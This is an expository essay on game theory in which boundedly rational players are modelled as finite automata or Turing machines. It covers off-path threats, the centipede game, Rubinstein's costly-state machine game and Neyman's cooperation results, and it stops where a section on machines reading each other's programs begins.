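# Modelling bounded players as algorithms in game theory, and what they would do off the equilibrium path

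## Games, machines and moves that are never made

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which one participant's best choice depends on what the others do. Its standard models assume players who reason flawlessly and without effort. Since the 1980s, to study players with exactly specified limits, some theorists have replaced this ideal reasoner with an algorithm: a machine with a few internal states, a general-purpose computer, or a program whose payoff falls as it computes more. This makes an older problem harder to ignore. Whether a player's behaviour is optimal depends partly on what would happen after moves it never makes, and if the player is a fixed program, it is not obvious what "if it had made that move" means.

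### Game trees, strategies and empty threats

An extensive game describes players who move in sequence, and theorists usually draw it as a tree. Osborne (2004), in *Extensive Games with Perfect Information*, builds it from four parts: the players, the complete sequences of moves that can occur, a rule that says who moves after each incomplete sequence, and each player's preferences over the complete sequences, normally written as numbers called payoffs. In Osborne's games everyone sees all earlier moves. If a player cannot see them all, the tree needs information sets, which are groups of points that the player about to move cannot tell apart. All the points in an information set must therefore belong to the same player and offer the same actions, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* explains. To represent simultaneous choice, theorists can draw one player as moving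 second and put all of that player's points into a single information set.

A strategy assigns an action to every point (or information set) at which the player might have to move, so it includes more than a plan would. Suppose a player can end the game with its first move but would move again if it did not. A strategy that ends the game at once must still name an action for the second move, even though the strategy itself rules that move out. Osborne agrees with readers who find "strategy" an inappropriate word for this, but he keeps the definition because one of the central solution concepts depends on the superfluous actions.

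A best response is a strategy that gives a player the highest payoff against given strategies of the others. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies, one per player, in which each is a best response to the rest. In symbols, a combination s* is a Nash equilibrium if, for every player i and every alternative strategy r that i could use,

u_i(s*_i, s*_−i) ≥ u_i(r, s*_−i),

where u_i is player i's payoff and s*_−i stands for what everyone else does. The strategies may be mixed, which means that a player picks among its actions with fixed probabilities.

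Osborne's entry game shows what this definition lets through. A challenger decides whether to enter a market. If it enters, the incumbent either acquiesces or fights. The challenger's payoff comes first in each pair:

| | Incumbent: acquiesce | Incumbent: fight |
|---|---|---|
| Challenger: in | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Challenger: out | 1, 2 | 1, 2 |

The two Nash equilibria are (in, acquiesce) and (out, fight). In the second, the challenger stays out because it gets 1 by staying out and would get 0 by entering and being fought. The incumbent gets 2 whatever it plans, because the challenger stays out, so it does no worse by planning to fight. But if the challenger did enter, the incumbent would get 0 by fighting and 1 by acquiescing, so it would have no reason to carry out the threat that keeps the challenger out. Game theorists call this an empty threat.

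Subgame perfection rules it out and leaves only (in, acquiesce). A subgame is the part of the game that remains after some sequence of moves, and a subgame perfect equilibrium is a combination of strategies that forms a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including those that play never reaches.

Osborne argues that this adds requirements to Nash equilibrium only at points that play does not reach when everyone follows the equilibrium. Suppose a strategy is optimal at the start, but after its first move the player could gain by switching to something else. Then the player could have done better from the start by choosing the strategy that makes the same first move and then switches, so the original strategy was not optimal. Any Nash equilibrium is therefore already optimal wherever play actually goes, and the two concepts differ only in off-path choices, which are the choices players would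 make at the unreached points. Players face these choices after a deviation, a move that differs from the one the equilibrium prescribes.

The standard way to find subgame perfect equilibria in a finite game of perfect information is backward induction. The theorist solves the last moves first, uses those answers to solve the moves before them, and works back to the start. The method yields a single answer only when there are no ties. If fighting gave the incumbent 1 instead of 0, it would be indifferent after entry, and both equilibria of the entry game would be subgame perfect.

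### A three-move centipede

The game that has caused most of the trouble is the centipede, which the economist Robert Rosenthal introduced in 1981. Two players alternate, and each can go "down", which ends the game, or "across", which passes the move on. A version with three moves is enough for nearly everything that matters here. Player I's payoff comes first:

| Move | Who moves | Going down gives | Going across |
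|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Player I | 1, 0 | passes the move to II |
| 2 | Player II | 0, 2 | passes the move back to I |
| 3 | Player I | 3, 1 | ends the game with 2, 4 |

At the third move, player I compares 3 with 2 and goes down. Player II expects this, so at the second move it compares the 2 it gets from going down with the 1 it would get if player I moved again, and goes down. Player I expects that, compares 1 with 0, and goes down at the first move. Both players plan to go down at every point, so the game ends after one move, with 1 for player I and 0 for player II. Both would have done better if the game had reached the third move, whichever option player I chose there.

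The backward-induction strategies are not the only Nash equilibrium. Suppose player II would go across with probability p. If player I goes across and then down, it gets 3 with probability p and 0 otherwise, an average of 3p. Going down immediately is therefore still a best response as long as 3p is at most 1. Any p up to 1/3 supports an equilibrium in which player I goes down at once, because player II never moves and so its plan doesn't affect its payoff. In *Rationality and Backward Induction*, Binmore singles out an equilibrium of this kind in his own three-move centipede, where player II would go across with probability exactly 1/3, which makes player I indifferent between its two opening moves. Binmore thinks theorists have dismissed such equilibria too readily.

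Subgame perfection does dismiss it, on the ground that player II would do better to go down if it ever had to move. But that judgement depends on q, the probability player II assigns to player I going across at the third move too. Going across gives player II an average of (1 − q) × 1 + q × 4, or 1 + 3q, which is more than the certain 2 from going down whenever q is above 1/3. So player I's opening move depends on p, p depends on q, and nobody observes any evidence about either number when everyone follows the equilibrium.

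### Finite automata and Turing machines

The simplest algorithmic player is the finite automaton. Rubinstein (1998), in *Modeling Bounded Rationality*, defines it for repeated games, in which the same players play the same small game round after round. It has four components:

- a finite set of states;
- an initial state;
- an output function, which fixes the action in each state;
- a transition function, which fixes the next state from the current state and the other player's latest action.

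The machine in his first example has two states and plays the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player cooperates or defects. Both get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and the other player gets 0. The machine starts in a cooperative state and stays there as long as the opponent cooperates. After one defection, it moves to the other state and defects for ever. Theorists call this strategy "grim". If two grim machines play each other, they cooperate in every round and neither ever enters its second state. The unused state still makes cooperation worthwhile, because an opponent who defects gains 1 in that round and loses at least 2 in each round afterwards.

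In this definition, the transition function takes in the opponent's action but not the machine's own. Suppose a grim machine in its cooperative state malfunctions and defects once while the opponent cooperates. Its input is "cooperate", so it stays in the same state and cooperates in the next round. But the rule that Rubinstein states in words is to cooperate so long as *both* players always have, and under that rule the machine should now defect for good. Rubinstein acknowledges this gap. His machines implement plans of action, which leave out histories that the plan itself excludes, and this is enough for Nash equilibrium. A full game-theoretic strategy requires a transition function that depends on both players' actions. The modeller's choice of inputs therefore determines whether a machine has an off-path choice after its own deviation.

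Finite automata cannot carry out every rule. Rubinstein's example is a player who cooperates once and defects once, then cooperates once and defects twice, and so on, adding one defection each time. The player must count ever longer runs of defections, which eventually requires more states than any finite automaton has.

A Turing machine has no such limit. It also has finitely many states, but it works on an endless tape divided into cells, each holding one symbol. At each step, the current state and the symbol under the machine's head determine the next state, the symbol to write in place of the old one, and whether the head moves left or right. The machine halts when it enters one of a set of terminal states. According to Church's thesis, which most mathematicians accept, this simple device can carry out anything that people would call a step-by-step calculation. But a machine this powerful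 may run for ever. A player that never finishes calculating still has to do something in the game, so Rubinstein gives each player a default action for that case. He calls this assumption arbitrary, and concludes from having to make it that an ordinary description of a game leaves out details that become essential once deliberation is part of the model.

### Why a correct program makes deviations puzzling

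An automaton for player I in the centipede game can have two states, both of which output "down". It starts in the first and passes to the second if player II goes across. This specifies the backward-induction strategy, including its instruction for the third move. But when the machine runs, it outputs "down" and the game ends, so it never reaches the second state.

Suppose player II knows this program but still gets a turn to move. A machine in the first state outputs "down", so an observed "across" contradicts the program. Player II might conclude that the machine malfunctioned once and will work properly from now on, in which case q is close to 0 and player II should go down. Or it might conclude that it had the wrong program in mind and faces one that always goes across. Then q is 1, and going across brings 4 instead of 2. Player II cannot use the program to decide which conclusion is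 right, because it has just observed a move that the program rules out. Player I needs to know which conclusion player II would draw before it can work out whether "down" was the right opening move.

Binmore had made the same point about rational players in general. What keeps such a player on the equilibrium path is its estimate of what would follow a deviation; "but, if he were to deviate, he would behave irrationally", and opponents would be foolish to ignore the evidence. From this he drew a requirement for any model of a player: it must have room for irrational behaviour as well as rational behaviour. (Whether common knowledge of rationality nonetheless implies backward induction is a long dispute between him and Robert Aumann, which *Interpreting Knowledge in the Backward Induction Problem* (2011) tries to settle by reinterpreting "knowledge".)

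Grüne-Yanoff and Lehtinen, in *Philosophy of Game Theory*, report Rubinstein's proposal that the off-path part of a strategy represents an opponent's belief rather than the player's own conduct. On this reading, player I's instruction for the third move stands for player II's belief about what player I would do there. This explains why a strategy includes instructions that are never carried out. But the same problem then arises for the belief, since what player II believes after seeing "across" should surely take that move into account. In games with more players, Grüne-Yanoff and Lehtinen point out, the proposal also requires all of a player's opponents to hold the same belief about what that player would do off the path, because one strategy can represent only one belief. This is a lot to assume, since none of them has ever met those situations.

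### Binmore's case for machines

Ken Binmore, then at the London School of Economics, drew game theorists' attention to machine players in a two-part essay, *Modeling Rational Players*. He opens the first part (Binmore, 1987) by complaining that, for games in which a move may convey information to other players, it is easy to name at least ten rival equilibrium notions, each with a serious claim to be the right one. In the second part (Binmore, 1988), he explores what it takes to model "rational players" as computing machines.

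Some of Binmore's reasons for modelling players as machines appear in Dekel's reply to a later Binmore survey, *Discussion of "Foundations of Game Theory"*. Dekel quotes Binmore as holding that to face the issue of conscious choice squarely "would involve actively modeling the players as computing machines". Binmore was objecting to a style of model, associated with Aumann, in which a "state of the world" describes everything, including what each player does. Players in such a model don't choose anything, because the state already specifies their actions. According to Dekel, Binmore also wanted a model that could characterise what players would do if they were a little different.

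The second reason bears directly on the centipede game. If player II is to reason about what went wrong with player I, it helps to model player I as something that can go wrong in particular ways. An automaton has an output function and a transition function, so a modeller can change one entry and compute what the altered machine does at the third move. The description "player I always picks the best action" has no parts to change, so there is no natural way for it to be slightly wrong.

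Dekel agreed that the foundations needed work but doubted that machines deserved a special place in that work. A Bayesian model, in which players hold probabilistic beliefs and maximise expected payoff, can allow for choice by excluding each player's own action from that player's set of states. He argued that the existing work on automata already fits this framework, as the assumption that players prefer simple strategies. He also thought that relying on intuition was unavoidable, because the claim that automata approximate human decision-making well is itself a hypothesis that someone has to find plausible.

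Dekel's sharpest doubt concerns the "little different" players. If a player with unusual payoffs and a player with faulty reasoning make the same surprising move, an outsider cannot tell them apart. When player I unexpectedly plays "across", player II cannot tell whether player I is broken or simply likes the idea of player II getting 4. Dekel is probably right about this, so machines are not the only way to explain where deviations come from. But player II still needs a value for q, whether it thinks in terms of odd payoffs or odd programs, and that value has to come from some account of deviations.

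### Thought or trial and error

Two different accounts explain how players reach equilibrium. In the one Binmore called eductive, each player works out what the others will do from the structure of the game and from what it knows about their reasoning. In the evolutive account, people or populations play repeatedly and drop the strategies that do badly.

The eductive account makes strong assumptions about the players. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that for a Nash equilibrium without randomisation, the known sufficient conditions include each player's knowing what the others will choose, which is close to assuming the result. The evolutive account assumes less. In John Nash's own version, which van Damme (2002), in *Strategic Equilibrium*, describes as the "mass-action" interpretation, short-sighted players learn over time. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that players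 in an infinitely repeated game can come arbitrarily close to equilibrium play while knowing only their own payoffs and how much they discount the future. Each player starts with beliefs about the others' strategies, does what is best given those beliefs, and updates them after every round. The encyclopedia cautions that learning may take longer than the interaction lasts, and that some adjustment processes never settle down.

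A Turing machine that computes an action from descriptions of the game and its opponent is an eductive player, while a population of small automata in which those with higher payoffs multiply is an evolutive one. These automata do not think, which is partly why Rubinstein leaves evolutionary models out of his book.

The eductive and evolutive accounts fail for different reasons off the equilibrium path. The eductive player runs into the contradiction above because it has to reason about a move that its own theory of the opponent excludes. The evolutive player doesn't rely on such a theory, but it has no data about moves that are never made. Osborne observes that in the entry game, a challenger who always stays out never finds out what the incumbent would do. His remedy is to suppose that on rare occasions people make mistakes or experiment, so that in the long run everyone sees everything.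 Without that supposition, if a population of centipede players always opens with "down", nothing constrains what player II would do at the second move. Player II's probability of going across could drift anywhere between 0 and 1/3 before any player I had a reason to behave differently. Adjustment by itself therefore gives no reason to expect the backward-induction plan rather than Binmore's equilibrium with p at 1/3.

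### What the modeller has to decide

A modeller who represents a player as a machine must make several decisions, and the early ones limit the later ones. The first is the type of machine. If each state of a finite automaton reduces the player's payoff, for instance, the player has a reason to delete the states the automaton never enters, and those may be the ones that carry out its threats. The second is what the machine can read: the opponent's moves, its own moves as well, or the opponent's entire program. The modeller must then say what the program would do at points it never reaches. For a deterministic program, this requires a logical counterfactual, a statement about what would follow if the program gave an output that it provably does not give.

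Many theorists avoid impossible if-clauses by assuming that players err with small probabilities, known as trembles. A slip affects one move and carries no information about the next, whereas a faulty program will show its fault again. In the centipede game, q is near 0 if errors are slips but may be well above 1/3 if they come from a faulty program. The modeller therefore also has to state which errors are correlated, and what a player who sees one error should believe about the others. These assumptions are needed to test whether behaviour is optimal at every point, reached or not, and the test changes if working out the best action itself uses resources. A program that runs the test on its own behaviour has to reason about its own output before producing it. The modeller also has to check whether all these assumptions can hold in one model at once.

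## Finite automata: what happens to threats when memory is limited or costly

A modeller who represents players as finite automata can make memory scarce either by capping the number of states a machine may have or by allowing machines of any size but subtracting from the player's payoff for each state. Either way, theorists measure the complexity of a strategy by the number of states in the smallest machine that carries it out. The choice affects threats, because a player with states to spare under a cap loses nothing by keeping a punishment state that its machine never enters, but has a reason to delete it when each state lowers the payoff.

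Restricting players to finite automata makes little difference by itself. According to the folk theorem, the basic result on infinitely repeated games, patient players can sustain almost any feasible pair of average payoffs in a Nash equilibrium, as long as each player gets at least what it could secure against a hostile opponent. In the Prisoner's Dilemma that minimum is 1, because a player who always defects never gets less. Rubinstein shows that finite automata can sustain the same payoffs. Each machine repeats a fixed cycle of moves that yields the desired averages, and has one extra state in which it defects for ever if the opponent departs from the cycle. If both players keep to the cycle, neither machine enters the extra state.

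### The machine game

Rubinstein (1986), in *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, put a price on that extra state. In his machine game, each player chooses a machine once, at the start, and the two machines then play the Prisoner's Dilemma for ever. The payoffs are again 3 each for cooperating, 1 each for defecting, and 4 and 0 when only one player defects. (The numbers in the 1986 paper are all lower by one, which makes no difference.)

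In Rubinstein's model, a player pays a small fee in every round for each state in its machine, whether or not the machine uses that state. He studied the limiting case in which the fees only break ties. Players then have lexicographic preferences, which means they maximise average payoff first and, among machines that do equally well, prefer the one with the fewest states. Rubinstein and Abreu (1988), in *The Structure of Nash Equilibrium in Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, extended the analysis to players who trade payoff against complexity, for example by subtracting a fixed amount for each state. The fee covers running a machine but not finding the best one, which may be harder.

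Two grim machines, which punish a single defection by defecting for ever, are not an equilibrium of this game. Neither ever enters its defecting state when they meet, so player I could switch to a one-state machine that always cooperates. Player I would still get 3 in every round and would use one state fewer, which is a gain however small the fee is. Player II would then do best with a one-state machine that always defects, earning 4 a round, and player I's best response to that is also to always defect. Two machines that always defect are an equilibrium, since each has the fewest possible states and neither player can get more than 1 a round against permanent defection.

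Tit for tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's previous move, fails for the same reason. Two such machines never punish each other, so each player can delete the state used for punishment.

### Showing the threat first

Cooperation survives if the punishing state has something to do. Rubinstein's example is a two-state machine that starts by defecting:

| State | Action | If the opponent cooperates | If the opponent defects |
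|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (initial) | defect | stay in state 1 | go to state 2 |
| 2 | cooperate | stay in state 2 | go to state 1 |

When two of these machines meet, both defect in the first round and cooperate from then on, so each player gets 1 in the first round and 3 in every later round. Rubinstein interprets the opening round as a display of the ability to punish. A player can no longer save a state by deleting the punishing one, because a machine with only state 2 would cooperate in the first round, the opponent's machine would stay in state 1, and the player would get 0 forever.

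Whether a player gains by defecting later depends on the discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the value of a payoff one round from now relative to the same payoff today. A player who defects in the cooperative phase earns 4 instead of 3 but sends the opponent's machine back to state 1. The player's best response is then to defect again, which earns 1 and returns the opponent's machine to cooperation. Over the two rounds, the player gets 4 + δ by defecting and 3 + 3δ by cooperating, and later payoffs are the same either way. Cooperating is better if 3 + 3δ > 4 + δ, that is, if δ is above 1/2.

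If the fee does more than break ties, it also has to be small enough to preserve the equilibrium. The only smaller machine worth considering is the one that always defects, which gets 1 and 4 in alternate rounds against the machine in the table. With δ at 0.9, its discounted average is about 2.42 per round, compared with 2.80 for the two-state machine. The equilibrium therefore holds as long as the fee for the second state is less than about 0.38 on the same scale. *Equilibrium Thresholds in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with State Costs* (2026) examines more generally how the existence of equilibria changes as the fee per state rises.

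### What every equilibrium looks like

Rubinstein and Abreu derived properties that every equilibrium of the two-player machine game must have. One obvious property is that play enters every state of each machine at some point, because a player would otherwise delete the unused state.

The two machines must have equally many states, though this is less obvious. Suppose player I's machine has m states. Given that machine, the past affects player II's future payoffs only through the machine's current state. So player II has a best response that assigns one action to each of the m states, and a machine with m states can carry it out by tracking player I's machine. Player II therefore never needs more states than player I, and by the same argument player I never needs more than player II. The argument also shows that an equilibrium of the machine game is an equilibrium of the ordinary repeated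 game, where states are free, because a best response never requires more states than the player already has.

The property with the largest effect on payoffs concerns which actions can occur together. Rubinstein illustrates it with machines that begin with some rounds of mutual defection and then repeat a cycle of four rounds:

| Round of the cycle | Player I | Player II |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | cooperate | cooperate |
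| 2 | cooperate | cooperate |
| 3 | cooperate | defect |
| 4 | defect | cooperate |

Player I uses three cooperating states to count the rounds before it defects. But player II defects in the third round, so player I's machine could have a single cooperating state and leave it in response to that defection. This would produce the same play with two fewer states. Rubinstein compares player I to a paratrooper who has to jump just after a colleague. The colleague has to count to 100, but the paratrooper can watch him instead of counting to 101.

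Whenever a player repeats an action while the opponent's action changes, the player can merge two states in this way and let the opponent's move determine what comes next. So in equilibrium, each action of player I must always occur with the same action of player II. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this means the two players' actions either match in every round or differ in every round.

The states follow an equally strict pattern. Play consists of an introduction, which may be empty, followed by a cycle that repeats forever. Each machine is in a different state in every period of the introduction and the first turn of the cycle, so either machine's state can always be worked out from the other's.

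These restrictions remove most of the payoffs that the folk theorem allows. For example, patient players could sustain averages of 2 for one and 3 for the other if states were free, but not with lexicographic costs, which confine the averages to the line from (1, 1) to (3, 3) or the line from (1, 3) to (3, 1). Rubinstein and Abreu call the change a "striking discontinuity", since a cost that only breaks ties produces it.

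### Free reactions and second thoughts

These equilibria use every state but not every transition between states. In the threat-displaying machine, the return from state 2 to state 1 never happens when both players follow the equilibrium. It still deters defection, and including it carries no penalty because the model penalizes only the number of states.

In 1990, Banks and Sundaram counted transitions as well as states in a machine's complexity. *Equilibrium Thresholds in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with State Costs* summarises the result: the players choose an equilibrium of the one-round game in every period, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma means permanent defection. Rubinstein sets the proof as an exercise and lists its steps. In equilibrium each machine has as many transitions as states, so each state has one transition out, the one that play follows. Such a machine goes through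 the same sequence of actions whatever the opponent does, so the opponent has no reason to do anything except maximise its payoff in the current round. The cooperative equilibria of the machine game therefore depend on off-path reactions not counting towards a machine's complexity.

They also depend on players keeping the machines they chose. After the first round of the threat display, state 1 is no longer needed, and a player who could replace its machine would drop that state. The solution concept in the 1986 paper, semi-perfect equilibrium, requires that neither player want to change its machine at any round that play reaches. Under this requirement, all states must recur forever, and Rubinstein proved that mutual cooperation is impossible.

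His proof starts from a cycle of mutual cooperation and mutual defection. If player I defects in a cooperative round, player II's machine can only respond by moving to some point in the cycle, because it has no other states. This hurts player I only if the skipped rounds would have given player I more than the cycle's average payoff. If no such defection benefited player I, some stretch of the skipped rounds would end with a cooperative round and still have an above-average payoff. The same reasoning applied to a defection in that last round would give another above-average stretch starting right after it. Because the cycle is finite, these stretches would eventually join up into one or more complete cycles with a higher average payoff than the cycle itself, which is impossible. So player I must benefit from defecting in at least one cooperative round.

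Permanent defection passes this test, and so does taking turns. In the simplest case, each machine has one state in which it cooperates once and then switches to the other state, whatever the opponent does. In the other state, it defects until the opponent cooperates. If the players start in opposite states, they alternate between payoffs of 4 and 0, averaging 2 each. Rubinstein describes this as an exchange of gifts in which a player doesn't mind if the other refuses a gift, but won't give again until it has received one. The state that punishes also receives gifts, so it is never idle. He compares deleting idle states to the way institutions and human abilities degenerate when nobody uses them regularly.

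The appropriate equilibrium concept depends on what the machine represents. If it is a routine that an organisation can't easily revise, it is reasonable to assume that players choose it once and for all. If players could instead revise their machines freely, they would need only one state at a time, as Rubinstein observes, and the interesting behaviour would be in the rule for when to change machines.

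### Choosing machines at random

The restriction to two kinds of path assumes that each player chooses one particular machine. *Bounded Computational Capacity Equilibrium* (Hernández and Solan, 2014) lets players choose at random among machines of the same size, and subtracts a fixed amount per state from the long-run average payoff. As this deduction shrinks towards zero, every feasible pair of payoffs that gives each player more than the minimum of 1 can again arise in equilibrium.

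Their example gives players I and II average payoffs of 7/6 and 19/6 over a six-round cycle: one round of mutual defection, two of mutual cooperation, and three in which player I cooperates while player II defects. When player I cooperates, player II cooperates in some rounds and defects in others, so Rubinstein and Abreu's result would rule this path out.

The machines begin with a long run of mutual defection, then play a long fixed sequence of cooperative and defecting blocks before settling into the six-round cycle. To save states, each machine reuses parts of the fixed sequence for the cycle. A reused state may have to accept both of the opponent's actions, because one occurs during the fixed sequence and the other during the cycle. An opponent who knew where these states were could choose the more profitable action there and escape punishment. Each player therefore picks at random which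 states to reuse. A large enough machine could find the reused states by experiment, but its extra states would reduce the player's payoff by more than the player would gain.

This is why the fee must be low enough that players keep their large machines, but high enough that searching for the reused states is not worthwhile. With lexicographic preferences, a player would add any number of states for the smallest gain in payoff, so the construction fails. Hernández and Solan leave open which payoffs are possible in equilibrium when players can randomise but memory only breaks ties.

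By the bounds in the proof, a suitable fee exists for this example only if the machines begin with more than 23 million rounds of mutual defection. The players accept this because they care only about long-run averages. The construction is hard to read as an account of how anyone behaves, but it shows that the restriction on payoffs depends on excluding random choice. The opening display is still necessary, because without it the players would again delete the states that punish.

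### Counting to the last round

Scarce memory can make cooperation possible where it would otherwise fail because the players know which round is the last. Rubinstein shows this with a stopping game of at most T rounds. In each round the players simultaneously choose whether to stop or continue, and the game goes on only if both continue. Each gets 3 for every round in which both continue. If both stop, each gets 1, and if only one stops, that player gets 5 and the other gets 0.

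With ten rounds, two players who never stop get 30 each. But a player who expects this from the other does best to stop in round 10, which earns 27 + 5 = 32. If the other player expects that, it does best to stop in round 9, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round. The only Nash equilibrium outcome is that both stop in round 1 and get 1 each.

A machine that stops in round t has to count to t, which takes t states. A machine that never stops needs only one state, as does a machine that stops at once. Suppose now that each state costs c, and that both players use machines that never stop. A player could gain 2 by stopping in the last round, but it would need T − 1 additional states to recognise that round. Never stopping is therefore an equilibrium only if

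c ≥ 2/(T − 1).

With ten rounds, c must be at least 2/9, or about 0.22. With 101 rounds, 0.02 is enough. Stopping at once is an equilibrium whatever the cost, and there are no other equilibria without randomisation.

With a cap of B states instead of a charge, never stopping is an equilibrium only if B < T. No permitted machine can then wait until the last round to stop, and stopping one round earlier gives a lower payoff than continuing (29 instead of 30 in the ten-round game). If B is at least T, every strategy is available and the cap has no effect.

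Memory costs thus remove states that deter deviations in the infinitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, but in the stopping game they remove states that a profitable deviation would need.

The stopping game also shows a limit to Osborne's argument that a Nash equilibrium is always optimal at the points play reaches. His argument relies on the player being able to choose a strategy that follows the original one up to some point and then switches. With a cap below T, no machine can do this at round T. Two machines that never stop reach the last round, and each continues there although stopping would bring 2 more. Each is still a best response because no permitted machine does better. Limited memory can therefore produce suboptimal choices on the equilibrium path as well as off it.

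### Caps far larger than the number of rounds

Cooperation can be sustained even when the caps are far larger than T, although a player needs only T states to count T rounds. Neyman (1985) proved this in *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma*. Neyman's *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata* states the theorem as follows. For any positive whole number k, there is a length T₀ such that, in every repeated Prisoner's Dilemma of T ≥ T₀ rounds, if both players' caps lie between T^(1/k) and T^k, then some mixed-strategy equilibrium gives average payoffs within 1/k of full cooperation.

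For example, if k is 3 and a million rounds is long enough, the caps can be anywhere from a hundred to a billion billion states. Most of these machines could easily count to a million, but the equilibrium works by requiring them to use their memory for something else.

Rubinstein explains the idea with a version of the stopping game in which machines also send messages. Each player has B states and picks one of B − 2 possible messages at random. If the opponent does not keep repeating that message, the player's machine stops the game. Being ready to repeat any of the B − 2 messages takes up nearly all of the opponent's B states.

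Suppose there are ten rounds and 1,000 possible messages. A player who wants to stop in the last round after one particular message needs nine states to count rounds, which leaves nine fewer for repeating other messages. The player gains 2 points if that message arrives, which happens with probability 1 in 1,000. With probability of about 9 in 1,000, they fail to repeat the message correctly, so the game ends early and they lose most of the 30 points. Since the number of messages can grow with the cap, the same argument works for a cap of any size.

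Neyman's own game has no separate messages, so the machines use their opening moves as a code. Ten moves, each either cooperate or defect, can encode any of 1,024 messages. If both machines complete the exchange correctly, they cooperate for nearly all the remaining rounds, but if either makes a mistake, both defect until the end.

Neyman (1998), in *Finitely repeated games with finite automata*, extended the result to two-player games in general and weakened the conditions on the caps. The result holds if at least one player's cap grows more slowly than exponentially with the length of the game and neither cap is too small. If both caps grow exponentially at a fast enough rate, cooperation disappears. A machine with 2^T − 1 states can have a separate state for every sequence of moves that the opponent might have made in a T-round Prisoner's Dilemma, so it can carry out any strategy. For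 100 rounds, this is about 10³⁰ states.

Caps also limit how severely a machine can punish. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the harshest punishment is permanent defection, which takes one state. In other games, punishing an opponent requires being unpredictable. An example is matching pennies, where two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. A finite machine must eventually repeat itself, so a sufficiently large opponent can learn the pattern and then win every round. But Ben-Porath (1993), in *Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, proved that this advantage vanishes as both machines grow if the larger machine's size is only a polynomial function of the smaller one's (its square or cube, say). Unequal memory therefore doesn't disable this kind of threat unless one machine is vastly larger than the other.

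### Rubinstein's doubts about the finite horizon

Rubinstein does not believe that any of these models resolves the "finite horizon paradoxes", which arise in games with a known end, such as the centipede game and the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where the standard solution strikes most people as unreasonable. He partly defends the assumption that counting takes effort, asking whether the reader has ever been told to turn right at the seventeenth intersection. He also finds it artificial that players in Neyman's game use their moves as a language.

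His main objection also applies to his own versions. He doubts that the reason people continue in the stopping game is that they are busy with something other than counting. He would not expect them to stop at once even if the game were short and they had the time and talent to analyse it. He suspects the real difficulty is that proof by induction, though standard in mathematics, is not part of routine human reasoning.

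The numbers support him for short games. The cost of memory can explain why players never stop cooperating in a ten-round game only if the nine extra states needed to count to ten together reduce a player's payoff by at least 2 points, or two-thirds of what a player gets from a round of cooperation. This is hard to believe, since people can easily count to ten.

He is also unconvinced by an approach from the economist Roy Radner, in which players deviate only if they gain more than some amount ε. Setting ε at 2 makes never stopping acceptable in a game of any length, even one with a single round. But the single-round game is a Prisoner's Dilemma, where stopping is better whatever the other player does.

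### Plans that nobody can observe

A machine can display a threat only if its opponent can see what it does. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players act in every round, so each machine observes the other's actions. When players move in turn, one of them may never get to act, and then nobody sees what it would have done.

Rubinstein describes a game in which player I either stops or passes the move to player II, who then shares or grabs. (The names of the actions are added here for readability.)

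| Play | Player I gets | Player II gets |
|---|---|---|
| I stops | 2 | 0 |
| I passes, II shares | 3 | 1 |
| I passes, II grabs | 1 | 3 |

If they play once, player II would grab, so player I stops. If they play repeatedly, both would prefer that player I pass and player II share. Suppose first that each machine could observe the other's plan in every round, including a plan that player II had no chance to carry out. The players could then display their threats in the opening rounds, with player I stopping and player II planning to grab, and afterwards pass and share.

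Now suppose that the machines observe only what happens. Rubinstein's argument that cooperation disappears has four steps:

1. By the merging argument, player II cannot share in some rounds and grab in others when player I passes. If sharing ever occurs, then player II shares every time it gets to move.
2. Player II can therefore use a one-state machine that always shares. In the rounds when player I stops, nobody observes the difference.
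3. Against a machine that always shares, player I's best response is a one-state machine that always passes.
4. But if player I always passes, player II does better to grab, which contradicts the assumption that it shares.

In the only equilibrium, player I always stops and player II has a one-state machine that would grab. This threat survives even though player II never carries it out, because it requires no extra states. Every machine needs at least one state, and that state must have some action.

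Piccione and Rubinstein (1993), in *Finite automata play a repeated extensive game*, proved in general that if states are costly and two machines repeatedly play a game in which the players move in turn and see all earlier moves, every equilibrium path repeats a single Nash equilibrium of the one-round game for ever.

Random choice matters here too. Andreozzi (2010), in *Trust is bound to emerge (In the repeated Trust Game)*, studies a similar game in which a sender decides whether to trust a receiver, who decides whether to reward that trust. Both get 0 if the sender does not trust and 1 if the receiver rewards trust. If the receiver does not reward trust, the receiver gets more than 1 and the sender takes a loss. Andreozzi finds a cooperative equilibrium in which some senders always trust, while others use a grim machine that stops trusting once a receiver fails to reward trust. Most receivers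 always reward trust, and a few never do.

Suppose that a receiver who does not reward gets 2 and leaves the sender with −1, the discount factor is 0.9, and a second state costs 0.01. In equilibrium, about 56% of senders use the grim machine and about 1.1% of receivers never reward. The grim machine's punishing state is worth its cost because senders who use the machine sometimes meet one of those receivers, just as the state would be useful against opponents who made occasional errors. If the state cost less, fewer receivers who never reward would be needed to justify it, and as its cost approaches zero, both players' payoffs approach 1.

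Permanent distrust is also an equilibrium, so it matters which of the two a population would reach. For the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, that depends on how the modeller treats the cost of states. As Andreozzi recounts, Binmore and Larry Samuelson found in 1992 that only machines that cooperate for most of the game are evolutionarily stable, meaning that a small group of newcomers with a different machine cannot displace them. They assumed that players care about long-run average payoffs and consider the number of states only to break ties. Oscar Volij let players accept a lower payoff in exchange for fewer states and found that only permanent defection is stable. Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels traced the disagreement to whether the cost of a state or the size of the invading group shrinks to zero first.

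In the trust game, Andreozzi lets players revise their machines from time to time and choose a best response to the current population. A distrustful population can then move to the cooperative equilibrium, while a population already close to cooperation stays there. The existence of this equilibrium is compatible with Piccione and Rubinstein's result, which covers only players who each choose a single machine with certainty, although the published version, *Evolutionary stability in repeated extensive games played by finite automata* (Andreozzi, 2013), presents it as contrary to that result.

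## Turing machines that read each other's programs

The automata in the machine game get information about each other only from moves, which is why a player has to display a threat during play to keep it. A modeller can instead give each machine the other's program before play starts. A punishment can then deter the opponent even if it never happens, because the opponent can read the instruction for it.

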